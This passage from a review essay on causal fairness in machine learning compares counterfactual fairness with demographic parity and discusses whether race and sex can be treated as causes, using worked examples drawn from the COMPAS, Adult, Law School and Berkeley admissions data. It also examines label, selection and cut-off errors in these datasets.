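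*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) goes further, arguing that the two requirements are basically equivalent. It gives a theorem for each direction.

The proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity is short. A counterfactually fair predictor gives people with any given record the same distribution of predictions as they would have received in the other group. Averaging over all the records in group 0 shows that its members as a whole would have received the same distribution in group 1. If the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, the actual members of group 1 receive that distribution too.

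For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and define its output as the hidden background factor. This factor is independent of the attribute because the original predictor satisfies parity. A new predictor that outputs only this factor doesn't change when the attribute changes, so it counts as counterfactually fair.

Silva rejects this second theorem, and the invented court example shows why. In that example, the criminal-history index W was either 2A + u for everyone, or u in group 0 and 2 − u in group 1, and both fit the data equally well. A score of W − 2A satisfies parity in both cases. It is counterfactually fair under the first equation, where it always equals u, but not under the second, where it is u in group 0 and −u in group 1. A person whose u is 1 would then score 1 in group 0 and −1 in group 1.

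Silva makes the point more generally with normally distributed scores. Each person would get one test score in group 0 and another in group 1, and the two scores have correlation ρ. We can estimate the distribution of scores in each group from the data, but not ρ, because nobody has both scores. Standardising scores within each group guarantees parity. But if someone in group 0 has a standardised score of 2, the standardised score they would get in group 1 has mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The standardised score is therefore counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, meaning everyone would have the same rank in either group.

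The two sides are partly proving different things. Rosenblatt and Witter say they are given only a predictor and can build any causal model around it. Silva treats the causal model as a fact about the world that the researcher may get wrong. Some causal model will make any predictor with parity look fair, much as De Lara and colleagues proved for their pairings, but this is too weak to call an equivalence because a critic can choose another model in which the same predictor is unfair.

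Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest case, but not in general. Parity can fail when a predictor uses a confounder such as age, as the earlier score of 0.5u + Z did. Fairness rules that allow some causal paths have no simple connection with parity either.

In an appendix to the 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues had already shown that parity follows if the attribute and the record together determine the background factors exactly, and any recorded variables the predictor also uses are independent of the attribute given those factors. The residual predictor meets both conditions if its model is true. The knowledge predictor does not, because a student's record gives only an estimate of knowledge. If the LSAT measured knowledge less precisely in one group, the estimates for that group would cluster more tightly around the average, even if knowledge were distributed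 the same way in both groups.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness implies parity | Background factors independent of the attribute, and a predictor that uses nothing else associated with it |
| The 2017 lemma, for predictors computed from records | The same independence, and records that reveal the background factors exactly |
| Parity implies counterfactual fairness | Freedom to choose the causal model, or knowledge of how each person's outcomes in the two worlds are related |

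### What the parity tests found on Law School

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six predictors of first-year grades on the Law School data, with students divided into four groups by race and sex. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the predictions and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. A small p-value is evidence that the predictor violates parity.

| Predictor | Error | p-value |
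|---|---|---|
| All columns | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| All columns except race and sex | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Residuals | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Standardised within each group | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Ranked within each group | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The last two methods take an ordinary prediction, work out where the student stands within their own group, and give the student the same standing in the whole population. Both achieved parity with a smaller error than the knowledge predictor, and neither needs a causal graph. Rosenblatt and Witter say these methods beat all three of the 2017 methods, but the residual predictor, which failed on parity, was more accurate. Their version of the 2017 paper's most cautious method is also the predictor that ignores race and sex, which Silva calls the diametric opposite of that method.

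The residual predictor's failure is the most informative result in the table. If race and sex only added a constant to everyone's grades and scores, and the residuals were independent of both, the predictor would satisfy parity. Kusner and colleagues note that this consequence can be falsified. Linear regression makes the average residual equal for each race and each sex, but the spread or shape of the distribution can still differ. The LSAT residuals differed between groups far more clearly than the college-grade residuals. Silva could not work out exactly what this version of the predictor does, but if it follows the 2017 method, its failure is evidence against the additive model. Such evidence is unusual because nobody can observe the model's counterfactuals.

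Equal group distributions don't determine which person gets which prediction. Rosenblatt and Witter plotted predictions for 40 black men and found that the 2017 methods ranked them in very different orders. They would prefer a fair predictor that keeps the ordinary predictor's order within each group. Silva ran a similar experiment with samples of 40 black students and found that even the ordinary predictor's order matched their actual grades poorly. That order is mostly noise, so there is little reason to preserve it.

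### Testing for a direct effect at Berkeley

The Berkeley admissions data are a simpler setting for these arguments, with only sex, department and decision. In 1973 the university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The 14-point gap that Plečko and Bareinboim use probably comes from the six largest departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this setting if nothing confounds sex. The proof holds even if a hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the decision. Under these assumptions, Berkeley's admissions were not counterfactually fair, even if every department treated men and women alike, because counterfactual fairness also forbids sex from affecting decisions through the choice of department.

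Most people want to know about the direct effect instead. In 1975 Peter Bickel and two co-authors compared men and women who had applied to the same department and found no pattern of discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, could affect both the choice of department and the admissions decision, which would make the comparison misleading.

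Bhadane and colleagues show that a test is still possible. For every department d, if sex has no direct effect, then

P(applied to d and admitted | man) + P(applied to d and rejected | woman) ≤ 1

and the same holds with the sexes exchanged. To see why, suppose that department d would admit a share q of all men if they applied. With no direct effect and no confounding of sex, it would also admit a share q of all women. Men who applied to d and got in are part of the share q, and women who applied to d and were rejected are part of the remaining 1 − q, so the two shares can't add up to more than 1. These conditions are called *instrumental-variable inequalities*, and Pearl introduced them in 1995 for a different purpose.

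The six largest departments satisfied every inequality easily, with no sum reaching 0.4. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the decisions is "undecidable" from these data, because models with and without a direct effect both fit. They conclude the same about a Dutch university that gave distinctions to 6.6% of its male doctoral students and 3.7% of its female ones. That gap remained when students in the same academic field were compared, so an analyst who assumes no hidden factors would call the awards unfair.

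The test is very weak when applicants are spread over many departments. Suppose a university admitted every man and rejected every woman. The sum for each department would then be the share of all male applicants who applied there plus the share of all female applicants who did. If no department attracted more than half of the applicants of either sex, the university would satisfy every inequality.

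COMPAS has the same difficulty, with criminal records in place of departments. Plečko and Bareinboim found a direct effect of race of 6 points on the vendor's predictions, assuming that no hidden factor affects both records and scores. If an analyst allows for such a factor, these inequalities could detect a direct effect only if one particular record were extremely common, and detailed records vary too much for that. The analyst would also have to assume that race has no confounders, an assumption Bhadane and colleagues make only for sex. They also don't account for how people were selected into the sample, which would be hard to justify for any of the three datasets.

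### Do causally fair decisions leave everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, ask what would happen if a college actually followed causal fairness rules. They imagine a college with a limited number of places, whose staff value both graduates and diversity. The value of admitting an applicant with record x is

u(x) = chance of graduating if admitted + λ if the applicant belongs to the target group

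People may disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, as long as it isn't negative. A policy is *strongly dominated* if some other feasible policy is better for every such λ.

The main theorem is that, for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies one of several causal fairness rules is strongly dominated. The rules include counterfactual fairness and its path-specific versions. "Almost every" has a technical meaning close to "all except by exact coincidence". The theorem also assumes that everyone ranks the applicants within a group in the same order and that no large block of applicants has exactly the same value.

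The proof starts from the fact that an undominated policy must have a single cut-off for each group. A rule called counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The first requirement determines one group's cut-off from the other's, and the number of places then determines both. Neither cut-off can then be adjusted to meet the second requirement, so the admission rates among applicants who would not graduate will be equal only by chance.

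Counterfactual fairness can be even more restrictive. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance. The rule requires this applicant's chance to average 90% over all the records they might have had in the other group. No record has a chance above 90%, so each of those records must have exactly 90%. If a change of race could lead to any test score, everyone in the other group must have a 90% chance. The same argument in reverse gives everyone in the applicant's own group a 90% chance, so the college has to hold a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance.

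An invented example shows how another admissions policy can beat a lottery on both graduates and diversity. A college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Group 0 has 60 strong applicants and group 1, the target group, has 40. Strong students graduate 90% of the time and weak ones 30%. A lottery would admit about 50 people from each group and produce about 60 graduates. The college could instead admit 49 strong applicants from group 0, and all 40 strong applicants and 11 weak ones from group 1. It would have 51 students from the target group and about 83 graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and found a policy with more graduates and more diversity than the best policy under each rule they tried.

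The lottery result does not hold if changing race always shifts a test score by the same constant, because a college can then satisfy the rule by setting the groups' cut-offs that far apart. The residual model of Law School assumes such a constant shift, so its predictor can distinguish between students. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect the real effects of race to vary more from person to person, and the failed parity test on the LSAT residuals also suggests this.

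The rule also lets decisions depend on anything that race doesn't affect. If the college knew applicants' ages, for example, it could admit them by age alone. In Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for COMPAS, race affects neither age nor sex but does affect criminal records. If changing a defendant's race could turn any criminal record into any other, a court that followed counterfactual fairness exactly could base release only on age and sex, which few people would call fair.

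Silva doesn't name this paper, but argues that nobody should expect counterfactual fairness alone to produce the best allocation of places. The rule restricts the information that goes into a prediction, and a college can add other aims, such as a minimum intake from some group, when it turns predictions into offers. This is a reasonable way to use a fair predictor, but the final offers may no longer be counterfactually fair, so the argument doesn't justify counterfactual fairness as a standard for decisions.

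A more basic objection is that the theorem assumes only graduates and diversity count. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) describes the view that only outcomes matter as one ethical position among several, with its own difficulties over uncertainty and over how to add up different people's interests. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect an applicant's chances may prefer a fair policy that produces fewer graduates, and the theorem doesn't cover that preference. The better policy in the example also sets a different cutoff for each race, which Title VII forbids employers to do with employment tests.

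The dominance theorem matters to a law school or court that wants to act on a predictor trained on COMPAS, Adult or Law School. It has no direct bearing on whether anyone discriminated against the people in those datasets, because none of them clearly records a decision of the kind the theorem covers. The 5% increase in error that Kusner and colleagues reported for their residual predictor measures only how well it forecasts grades. The Law School data contain no rejected applicants, so they can't show whom an admissions office would admit if it used that predictor.

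## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes

The theorems about selected samples and the earlier experiments both assume that it makes sense to ask what a person's record would have been if their race or sex had been different. Many statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars doubt this. If they are right, some of the effects researchers estimate from COMPAS, Adult and Law School have no clear meaning, however good the data are.

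### What a test changes and what it keeps

The reasoning behind the tests runs as follows:

1. A decision disadvantages someone because of race only if it would have been different had their race been different.
2. To find out, a researcher changes the race variable, keeps certain other things as they were, and recomputes the decision.
3. This works only if race is distinct from the things the researcher keeps.

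The third requirement is called *modularity*. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, define a variable as modular if one can intervene on it separately from the other variables in the model. In the invented court example, race (A) appears in the equation for criminal history, W = 2A + u, and again in the equation for the score, A + 0.5W. To compute the indirect effect, the analyst changes A only in the first equation, so the same defendant is black in one equation and white in the other. This calculation describes something real only if being black and having the record of a black defendant are separate things.

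Judges also disagree about what to hold fixed when they imagine changing a person's sex. In Bostock v. Clayton County, a 2020 US Supreme Court case, an employer had fired a gay man. The majority held his attraction to men fixed and reasoned that a woman attracted to men would have kept the job, so the firing was sex discrimination. The dissenters held his attraction to the same sex fixed and replied that the employer would also have fired a woman attracted to women. Mossé and colleagues argue that such choices are partly moral, because the facts about sex don't settle them.

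### Causes that nobody can manipulate

In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland raised an early objection to treating attributes such as race and sex as causes, with the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains his reasoning in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. A causal effect compares what would happen to the same unit under two treatments, such as a drug and a placebo. Holland held that an attribute like race can change only if the person becomes a different unit. On this view, a statement that race caused a high score would describe only an association between race and scores.

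Kohler-Hausmann describes a second difficulty, the timing of the change in race. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white makeup to see how New York treated him as a white man. But a Murphy who had been white from birth would have had different schooling, speech and perhaps humour, so he would differ from the real Murphy in more than race. Counterfactual fairness allows for this because everything that race influences can change too, whereas a direct effect requires the rest of the record to stay the same.

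Pearl's followers reject Holland's restriction. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) gives Pearl's example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although nobody can move it. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) lists *Race and Sex Are Causes*, a 2014 commentary by Clark and Madelyn Glymour, among the works arguing that something can in principle be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it in practice. Kusner and colleagues cite the same commentary when they argue that a plausible chain of causes from race to an outcome is enough for a claim of unfairness.

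Kusner and colleagues treat changing someone's race as a "notational shortcut" for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all at once is not. For a law student, these could include a different primary school, a different neighbourhood and teachers with different expectations.

This is a good answer to Holland, who asked only that a manipulation be possible in principle. But the Law School model doesn't specify the changes, and different changes would give different results. A student who had attended a better school from the age of five would probably gain more than a student whose law professors only believed they were white. The residual model shifts each student's grades and test score by the whole average difference between the groups, so the shortcut has to cover everything that makes the groups differ.

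### When the mediators are part of race or sex

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the argument about manipulation misses the main problem, which is what people take race to be. According to social constructivists, racial categories come from a history of slavery, segregation and immigration law. In their view, being black in the United States partly means having a certain position in a system that distributes housing, schooling and police attention. An analyst who removes these social facts to isolate "race alone" is left with only the signs of race, such as skin colour or a name.

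Hu and Kohler-Hausmann bring this objection to machine learning with an example from religion. If a causal graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection of Christ, an analyst could try to compute the direct effect of being Catholic with both held fixed. But Mass and the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Their relation to it is *constitutive*, like the relation of hydrogen and oxygen atoms to a water molecule, which is no longer water if one hydrogen atom is removed. In a causal relation, such as a thrown rock breaking a window, the rock exists before the window breaks, whereas the atoms make up the molecule at the same moment.

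They argue that the same goes for sex in the Berkeley admissions data. Part of what sex means in our society is that people regard mathematics as a subject for men. If so, sex and choice of department are not separate causes of admission, and the distinction between direct and indirect effects loses its moral importance.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main argument for this view compares sex with earlobe shape. An admissions officer who rejected applicants with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but would not commit the special wrong of sex discrimination. Sex is different because people treat men and women differently throughout society. They conclude that these patterns of treatment must be part of what sex is. This doesn't quite follow, because someone could think of sex as a bodily trait and still hold that penalising women is especially wrong because women face so many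 other disadvantages as a result of that trait.

Path-specific effects count harm that passes through mediators, but the constructivist objection still applies because, as Phenomenal World (2019) points out, the method begins by switching race from black to white at the top of a diagram. Kohler-Hausmann would instead define discrimination as acting on or reproducing an aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires a theory of the category and a theory of justice. The article deliberately supplies neither, so it offers no way to score a predictor.

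### Prior arrests and marital status

Prior arrests resemble an ordinary mediator because an arrest has a date and comes before the COMPAS score, and a black defendant with no record is no less black. This doesn't refute the constructivists, because their claim is about categories and they accept that individuals vary, just as a Catholic can skip Mass without changing what Catholicism is. For Broward County, the question is whether heavier policing is part of what it means to be black there. If it is, the 6 points that Plečko and Bareinboim call direct and the 7.73 points they call indirect are both responses to race, and a court could not excuse the 7.73 points merely by saying that they came from something other than race.

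How much this undermines the estimates depends on the equation. The COMPAS software applies a formula to questionnaire answers, and changing the number of arrests on the form doesn't change the formula. The equation for the score is therefore modular whatever one thinks race is. It is much more doubtful that the equation for criminal records is modular. Giving black defendants the records they would have had if they were white means imagining a county with different policing and perhaps different housing. Being black would mean something different in that county, and the data don't show what would happen there. The objection also applies more to estimates for rearrest than to estimates for the score, because a police officer may interpret the same record differently depending on whose it is.

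The clearest constitutive relation in the three datasets is in Adult's relationship column. A wife is by definition a married woman, so nobody can change her sex and keep the value "wife". Marital status is a less clear case, because both men and women marry, but marriage may mean different things for each. Suppose an employer pays single men and single women $45,000, married men $55,000 and married women $40,000, on the theory that husbands support families and wives leave to have children. Sex then makes no difference to pay among single workers, but a $15,000 difference among married ones.

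A causal model can represent this pay scale by letting the effect of marriage depend on sex. A constructivist would say that the employer is reacting to an idea of what wives are like, which is part of what it means to be a woman. The constructivist would therefore disagree with an analyst who took the zero effect of sex among single workers as evidence that the employer doesn't care about sex. Mossé and colleagues add that including such an interaction doesn't answer the constructivist's objection, because the model already assumes that sex and marital status are separable.

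Nabi and Shpitser's estimate for Adult partly avoids the problem by combining the direct effect of sex with its effect through marital status, but they accept the effects through education and occupation as fair. If mathematics is part of what sex means at Berkeley, then management or nursing could be part of what it means in Adult, and accepting those effects as fair would need a moral defence too.

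### The race that a decision-maker perceives

In 2011 the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed studying the person who makes a decision instead of the person it affects. The cause is then the race that the decision-maker perceives, for example when a prosecutor opens a file. Researchers can manipulate this perception by changing a name, as résumé experiments do. Anything that happened before the perception, including the defendant's prior record, can stay fixed.

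According to Kohler-Hausmann, this requires each decision-maker to have a single clear idea of "black" and of "white". All decision-makers must share these ideas, and it must not matter how they learn a person's race.

The researcher also has to choose the moment from which to measure the effect of race. When the US government sued a North Carolina sheriff over the treatment of Latino drivers, its expert used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate the effect of being Latino on warnings, citations and arrests. The judge objected that the analysis left out factors such as how drivers behaved towards the police. But officers observe that behaviour after they have stopped and seen the driver. If an officer's hostility provokes a driver, adjusting for the driver's behaviour would hide part of the discrimination.

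Kohler-Hausmann objects that the approach leaves out the history that produced the differences between files. That omission may be acceptable when testing whether one prosecutor discriminated, but not when testing whether the justice system did. Mossé and colleagues argue that the modularity problem recurs with perceived race, because perceiving someone as black may change how a prosecutor perceives their name or education. The dispute matters legally because, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

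None of the three datasets shows what race anyone perceived, and the COMPAS software perceives nothing.

### Race as a bundle

In 2016 the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", whose elements, such as names and neighbourhoods, researchers can study one at a time. Suk and Lyu apply a similar idea to exam questions. In the 1980s about 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a question about basketball on the SAT, a college entrance test. Suk and Lyu would ask how a girl would have answered with as much exposure to sports as boys typically have, rather than how she would have answered if she had been a boy.

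Their method splits sex into components that affect the answer by different routes, much as one can split a cigarette into nicotine and everything else. Ordinary smokers get both components at once, so data on them alone can't separate the two effects. Likewise, a table that records sex but not sports can't show which component produced the gap unless the researcher adds assumptions. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) goes further and proposes modelling people's social surroundings explicitly, because no feature of an individual can capture them.

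#### How much should vary with race?

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, challenges an assumption that Sen and Wasow share with the constructivists, that a causal effect of race has to hold everything else equal. Consider a prosecutor who reads files stating each person's race and prior record. In this invented example, the figures are the chance that the prosecutor files charges:

| | Long record | Short record | Share with a long record |
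|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| White | 50% | 20% | 40% |

For any given record, being black raises the chance of charges by 10 points. But the prosecutor would charge 51% of a typical set of black people's files and 32% of a typical set of white people's, a difference of 19 points. Leavitt counts both the 10-point and the 19-point differences as causal effects of race, because both compare how the same prosecutor would respond to different files.

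The choice can change a conclusion. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on campaigning in Spanish, Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits were the same, but they did show one when those traits varied with ethnicity.

Leavitt also answers the constructivists, arguing that a person's race can stay the same while the things associated with it vary. A white person arrested in Brownsville, a largely black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, is unusual but still white, because descent determines who counts as white.

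If we treat the COMPAS software as the decision-maker, the all-else-equal effect of race is zero when all 137 answers match, because the formula doesn't use race. The broader effect, which lets the answers vary with race, is the whole 17.5-point gap in predictions, so for a fixed formula it equals the disparity. Calling this broader effect causal is defensible, but doing so doesn't explain why the answers differ.

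#### Race as a coarser description

Mossé and colleagues keep race and its constituents in separate models. They compare race to the colour red. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, we can say that it pecked because the object was red or because it was crimson, and both explanations can be correct. Neither requires changing the object's colour while keeping its shade. Similarly, race could be a coarser description of someone's appearance, ancestry and social position.

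For this to work, different ways of changing race must have about the same effect, just as turning a crimson object cyan has the same effect on the bird as turning a scarlet one turquoise. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may differ. On a job application, replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically black university, could have a different effect from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". For COMPAS, the effects would differ greatly, because changing a defendant's appearance would not change the score, while changing the criminal record could raise or lower it considerably. The effect of race on the score therefore has no definite size until someone decides which constituents of race to change and how much weight to give each.

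### Keeping race fixed and changing the past

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, avoid switching race. They use *backtracking counterfactuals* to work out what earlier circumstances would have had to differ for the same person to get another outcome. The causal model's equations stay the same, and only the background factors change.

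In the court example, the person in group 1 has a criminal-history index of 3 and a score of 2.5. To score 1.5 within group 1, this person would need an index of 1, and so a u of −1 instead of 1. A member of group 0 scores 1.5 with an index of 3. The court therefore requires a much cleaner record from group 1 for the same score, and we can work this out without changing anyone's group.

The researcher has to decide which background factors people could have changed and which characteristics represent their opportunities. Bynum and colleagues then ask whether the characteristics that would go with a given prediction have the same distribution for an individual as for the population or another group.

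The researchers tried this on 5,000 students from the Law School data, with race and first-year grades each reduced to two categories. They tested four predictors, which were one that guessed at random, one that used every column, one that ignored race and sex, and the residual predictor from the 2017 paper. At first, only the residuals of LSAT scores and college grades counted as opportunities. When they added the LSAT score itself, all four predictors failed the test.

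Even random guessing can be unfair by this test. Suppose two groups average 38 and 30 on the LSAT, and a coin decides which students the predictor expects to do well. The chosen students will still average 38 and 30. From a similar result in a hiring simulation, Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness would require changing whatever caused the imbalance. The fairness test is detecting a gap in LSAT scores that no predictor could remove, so we learn little about a predictor from its failing the test.

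Backtracking avoids the modularity problem because it doesn't require imagining that a student had a different race. It still depends on equations that relate grades and test scores to race and sex, and on a moral judgement about whether the LSAT score counts as an opportunity. It can show that one group must do more than another to get the same prediction, but not what would have happened to someone if they had been of another race.

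### What a column of zeros and ones can support

The table shows what the estimates for the COMPAS vendor's predictions mean under each position. Race is coded as 1 for non-white defendants and 0 for white defendants.

| Position | Meaning of a change from 0 to 1 | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Holland | None, because race is an attribute | The groups' rates differ by 17.5 points |
| Kusner and colleagues | Many unlisted changes to a person's life | Race has a total effect of 13.7 points, if the causal graph is right |
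| Kohler-Hausmann | A change in the signs of race only | The gap may be discriminatory, but the split into direct and indirect effects can't settle it |
| Greiner and Rubin | A change in what a decision-maker perceives | None, without data on a decision-maker's perceptions |
| Sen and Wasow | A change in one element of race | Possibly the effect of a recorded element, such as prior offences |
| Leavitt | A different file, with as much else changed as the researcher chooses | An effect between 0 and 17.5 points, depending on that choice |
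| Mossé and colleagues | A change in some of the things that make up race | No single effect until someone specifies which things change |
| Bynum and colleagues | None, because race stays fixed | How different a record each group would need for a low score, given a causal model |

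## Errors in the labels, categories and cut-offs

A causal fairness test can give a wrong answer even when the researcher has the right causal graph and has settled what it means to change someone's race, because the columns in the dataset may not measure what their names suggest. Researchers auditing COMPAS and Adult found problems with the outcomes, the racial categories and the cut-offs. Some of these problems make little difference to a causal estimate, but others could reverse it.

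### Rearrest and reoffending

Most studies of COMPAS treat a new arrest as a sign that the defendant committed a new offence. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, object that nobody can observe all crime and that police patrol some areas more heavily than others, so the mismatch between arrests and offences differs by race. This is *label bias*, a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest. They add that the recorded outcome is a poor match for the decision to hold someone before trial. US courts accept few grounds for doing so, among them the risk of flight and the risk of violent crime, but ProPublica counted any new offence that led to a jail booking. It also followed some defendants after their case had closed, when the pretrial score no longer applied.

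The size of the bias depends on the offence. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing is not a major reason for the racial difference in arrests. Bao and colleagues are more cautious, because later research found that arrest rates for violent offences also vary with race. Using ProPublica's separate file on violent rearrest would probably reduce the label bias, but might not remove it.

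Nobody knows how many defendants in Broward County reoffended without being arrested, so Fogliato and colleagues worked out how much these missing cases could matter. They let α be the share of white defendants who reoffended without being arrested, and assumed that no black defendants did so and that there were no false arrests. Under these assumptions, white and black defendants reoffended at the same rate if α is 0.12. They call the assumptions implausible but say that dropping them does not change the results qualitatively.

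Equal rates might be expected to remove the racial difference in COMPAS's errors, which many researchers attribute to the difference in rearrest. Let n be the share of white defendants with no new arrest, and f the share who had no new arrest but got a medium or high score. The true false positive rate, meaning the share of white non-reoffenders with such a score, then lies between

(f − α) / (n − α) and f / (n − α)

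The lower figure applies if every hidden reoffender had a medium or high score, and the upper figure if none did. In ProPublica's data n is 0.606 and f is 0.142, so the range is 5% to 29%, compared with a rate of 45% for black defendants. A similar formula puts the share of white reoffenders with low scores between 37% and 60%, compared with 28% for black defendants. Both differences would therefore remain, and Fogliato and colleagues find that they would usually be larger than the ones ProPublica reported.

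In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reproduced these ranges with software that can handle other assumptions. If police catch white reoffenders at random, those they catch are a fair sample of all white reoffenders, so the share with low scores stays at 48% and the false positive rate falls to about 16%. This one assumption replaces two wide ranges with exact figures, which is why Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible.

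They also reviewed 14 fairness datasets and reported label bias in 69% of them and selection bias in 85%, though these percentages match counts out of 13 better than counts out of 14. On Adult, they allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and 5% of the population missing. In the worst case, a predictor trained to have equal error rates for two groups could then have the largest possible difference between those rates. Demographic parity was more robust because checking it doesn't require the true outcomes.

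Label bias could also change the result of Plečko and Bareinboim's business necessity test. If 8% of white defendants and no other defendants reoffended without being arrested, the groups would reoffend at the same rate despite the 8-point gap in rearrest. None of the 17.5-point gap in the vendor's predictions would then reflect a difference in reoffending.

### How one policing bias distorts two columns

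The main mediator, a defendant's prior record, also comes from arrest data, so it depends on earlier policing. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each and behave identically. In each group, 500 people have offended in the past, and 60% of them offend again. Of the other 500, 20% go on to offend. In both the earlier and later periods, police arrest a quarter of the offenders in group 0 and half of those in group 1.

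| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Offended in the past | 500 | 500 |
| Have a prior arrest | 125 | 250 |
| Offended later | 400 | 400 |
| Rearrested | 100 | 200 |
| Rearrest rate with a prior arrest | 15% | 30% |
| Rearrest rate without one | 9.3% | 16.7% |

An analyst who has only the arrests treats prior arrest as a mediator, and splits the 10-point gap in rearrest with the formulas from the COMPAS studies:

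direct = (0.30 − 0.15) × 0.125 + (0.167 − 0.093) × 0.875 = 0.083

indirect = 0.30 × (0.25 − 0.125) + 0.167 × (0.75 − 0.875) = 0.017

In this example a prior arrest does not affect what happens later, so the true direct effect is 10 points and the indirect effect is zero. The analyst finds an indirect effect of 1.7 points because people who tend to offend are more likely to have a prior arrest. A court that accepted the use of criminal records would excuse those 1.7 points, although they come from policing.

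Now suppose the analyst has perfect data on reoffending but still has only arrests as a record of past offending. Among people with a prior arrest, 60% of each group reoffend. Among people without one, 37.1% of group 0 and 33.3% of group 1 reoffend, because police missed more of group 0's past offenders. The estimated direct effect is −3.3 percentage points and the indirect effect is +3.3. The analyst would conclude that belonging to group 1 directly makes people less likely to offend, but also gives them criminal records that make them more likely to offend. Both conclusions are false, although the total effect of zero is correct. Correcting the outcome data is therefore not enough if the mediator, prior arrests, has the same bias.

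Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former New Orleans public defender, who makes a similar point about actual records. She says police there arrested black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests were weak evidence about a black man, but suggested that a white man was dangerous.

### The two-year cut-off in COMPAS

ProPublica collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow defendants for two years only if their COMPAS assessment took place before April 2014. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had applied this cut-off only to people with no new arrest. It kept anyone rearrested within two years, whatever the date of their assessment. The larger file therefore wrongly includes 998 recidivists, and every defendant in it assessed after the cut-off is a recidivist. Barenstein corrects the file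 by dropping all 998.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Rearrested, all defendants | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Rearrested, black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Rearrested, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Rearrested among those with medium or high scores, black | 63% | 55% |
| Rearrested among those with medium or high scores, white | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. ProPublica's main finding therefore stands. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, because the difference between the two groups in how often people with a medium or high score are arrested again grows from 4 percentage points to 6.

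The mistake inflated the rearrest rate by about a quarter, but it probably distorted causal estimates much less. Correcting it widens the gap in rearrest rates between black and white defendants from 12 to 13 percentage points and raises the odds ratio from about 1.6 to 1.7. The extra recidivists multiply the odds of rearrest in both groups by a similar factor, which mostly cancels in the odds ratio. The mistake should therefore have little effect on an estimate such as Nabi and Shpitser's odds ratio of 1.3 for the direct effect, as long as the extra recidivists resemble the others. Estimates in percentage points are more vulnerable, since their direct and indirect parts could change by different amounts.

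### Released defendants and recorded race

A court can observe whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. Bao and colleagues warn that racial differences in detention and bail can therefore distort the sample. Suppose that half of each group has a 60% risk of rearrest and the other half has a 20% risk. If a court releases everyone in group 0 but only the low-risk half of group 1, the observed rates are 40% and 20%. An analyst without a measure of risk would conclude that belonging to group 1 lowers the chance of rearrest by 20 percentage points, when it has no effect. ProPublica tried to subtract time in jail from the follow-up period, but its file doesn't clearly show who was released.

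The recorded race can also be wrong. Bao and colleagues cite a study of criminal justice records in which officers recorded the same person's race inconsistently for every group except black people. The COMPAS categories also treat Hispanic as a race, although many Hispanic people are white or black. Random mistakes in recording race usually make a gap look smaller. If group 0 averages 3 on a risk score, group 1 averages 5, and officers record a random fifth of group 1 as group 0, the gap between two equally large groups shrinks from 2 points to about 1.7. If officers are more likely to record people with long criminal records as belonging to group 1, the gap could grow instead, and some of the apparent effect of race on criminal records would be an effect of criminal records on the race officers wrote down.

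### Merging racial groups

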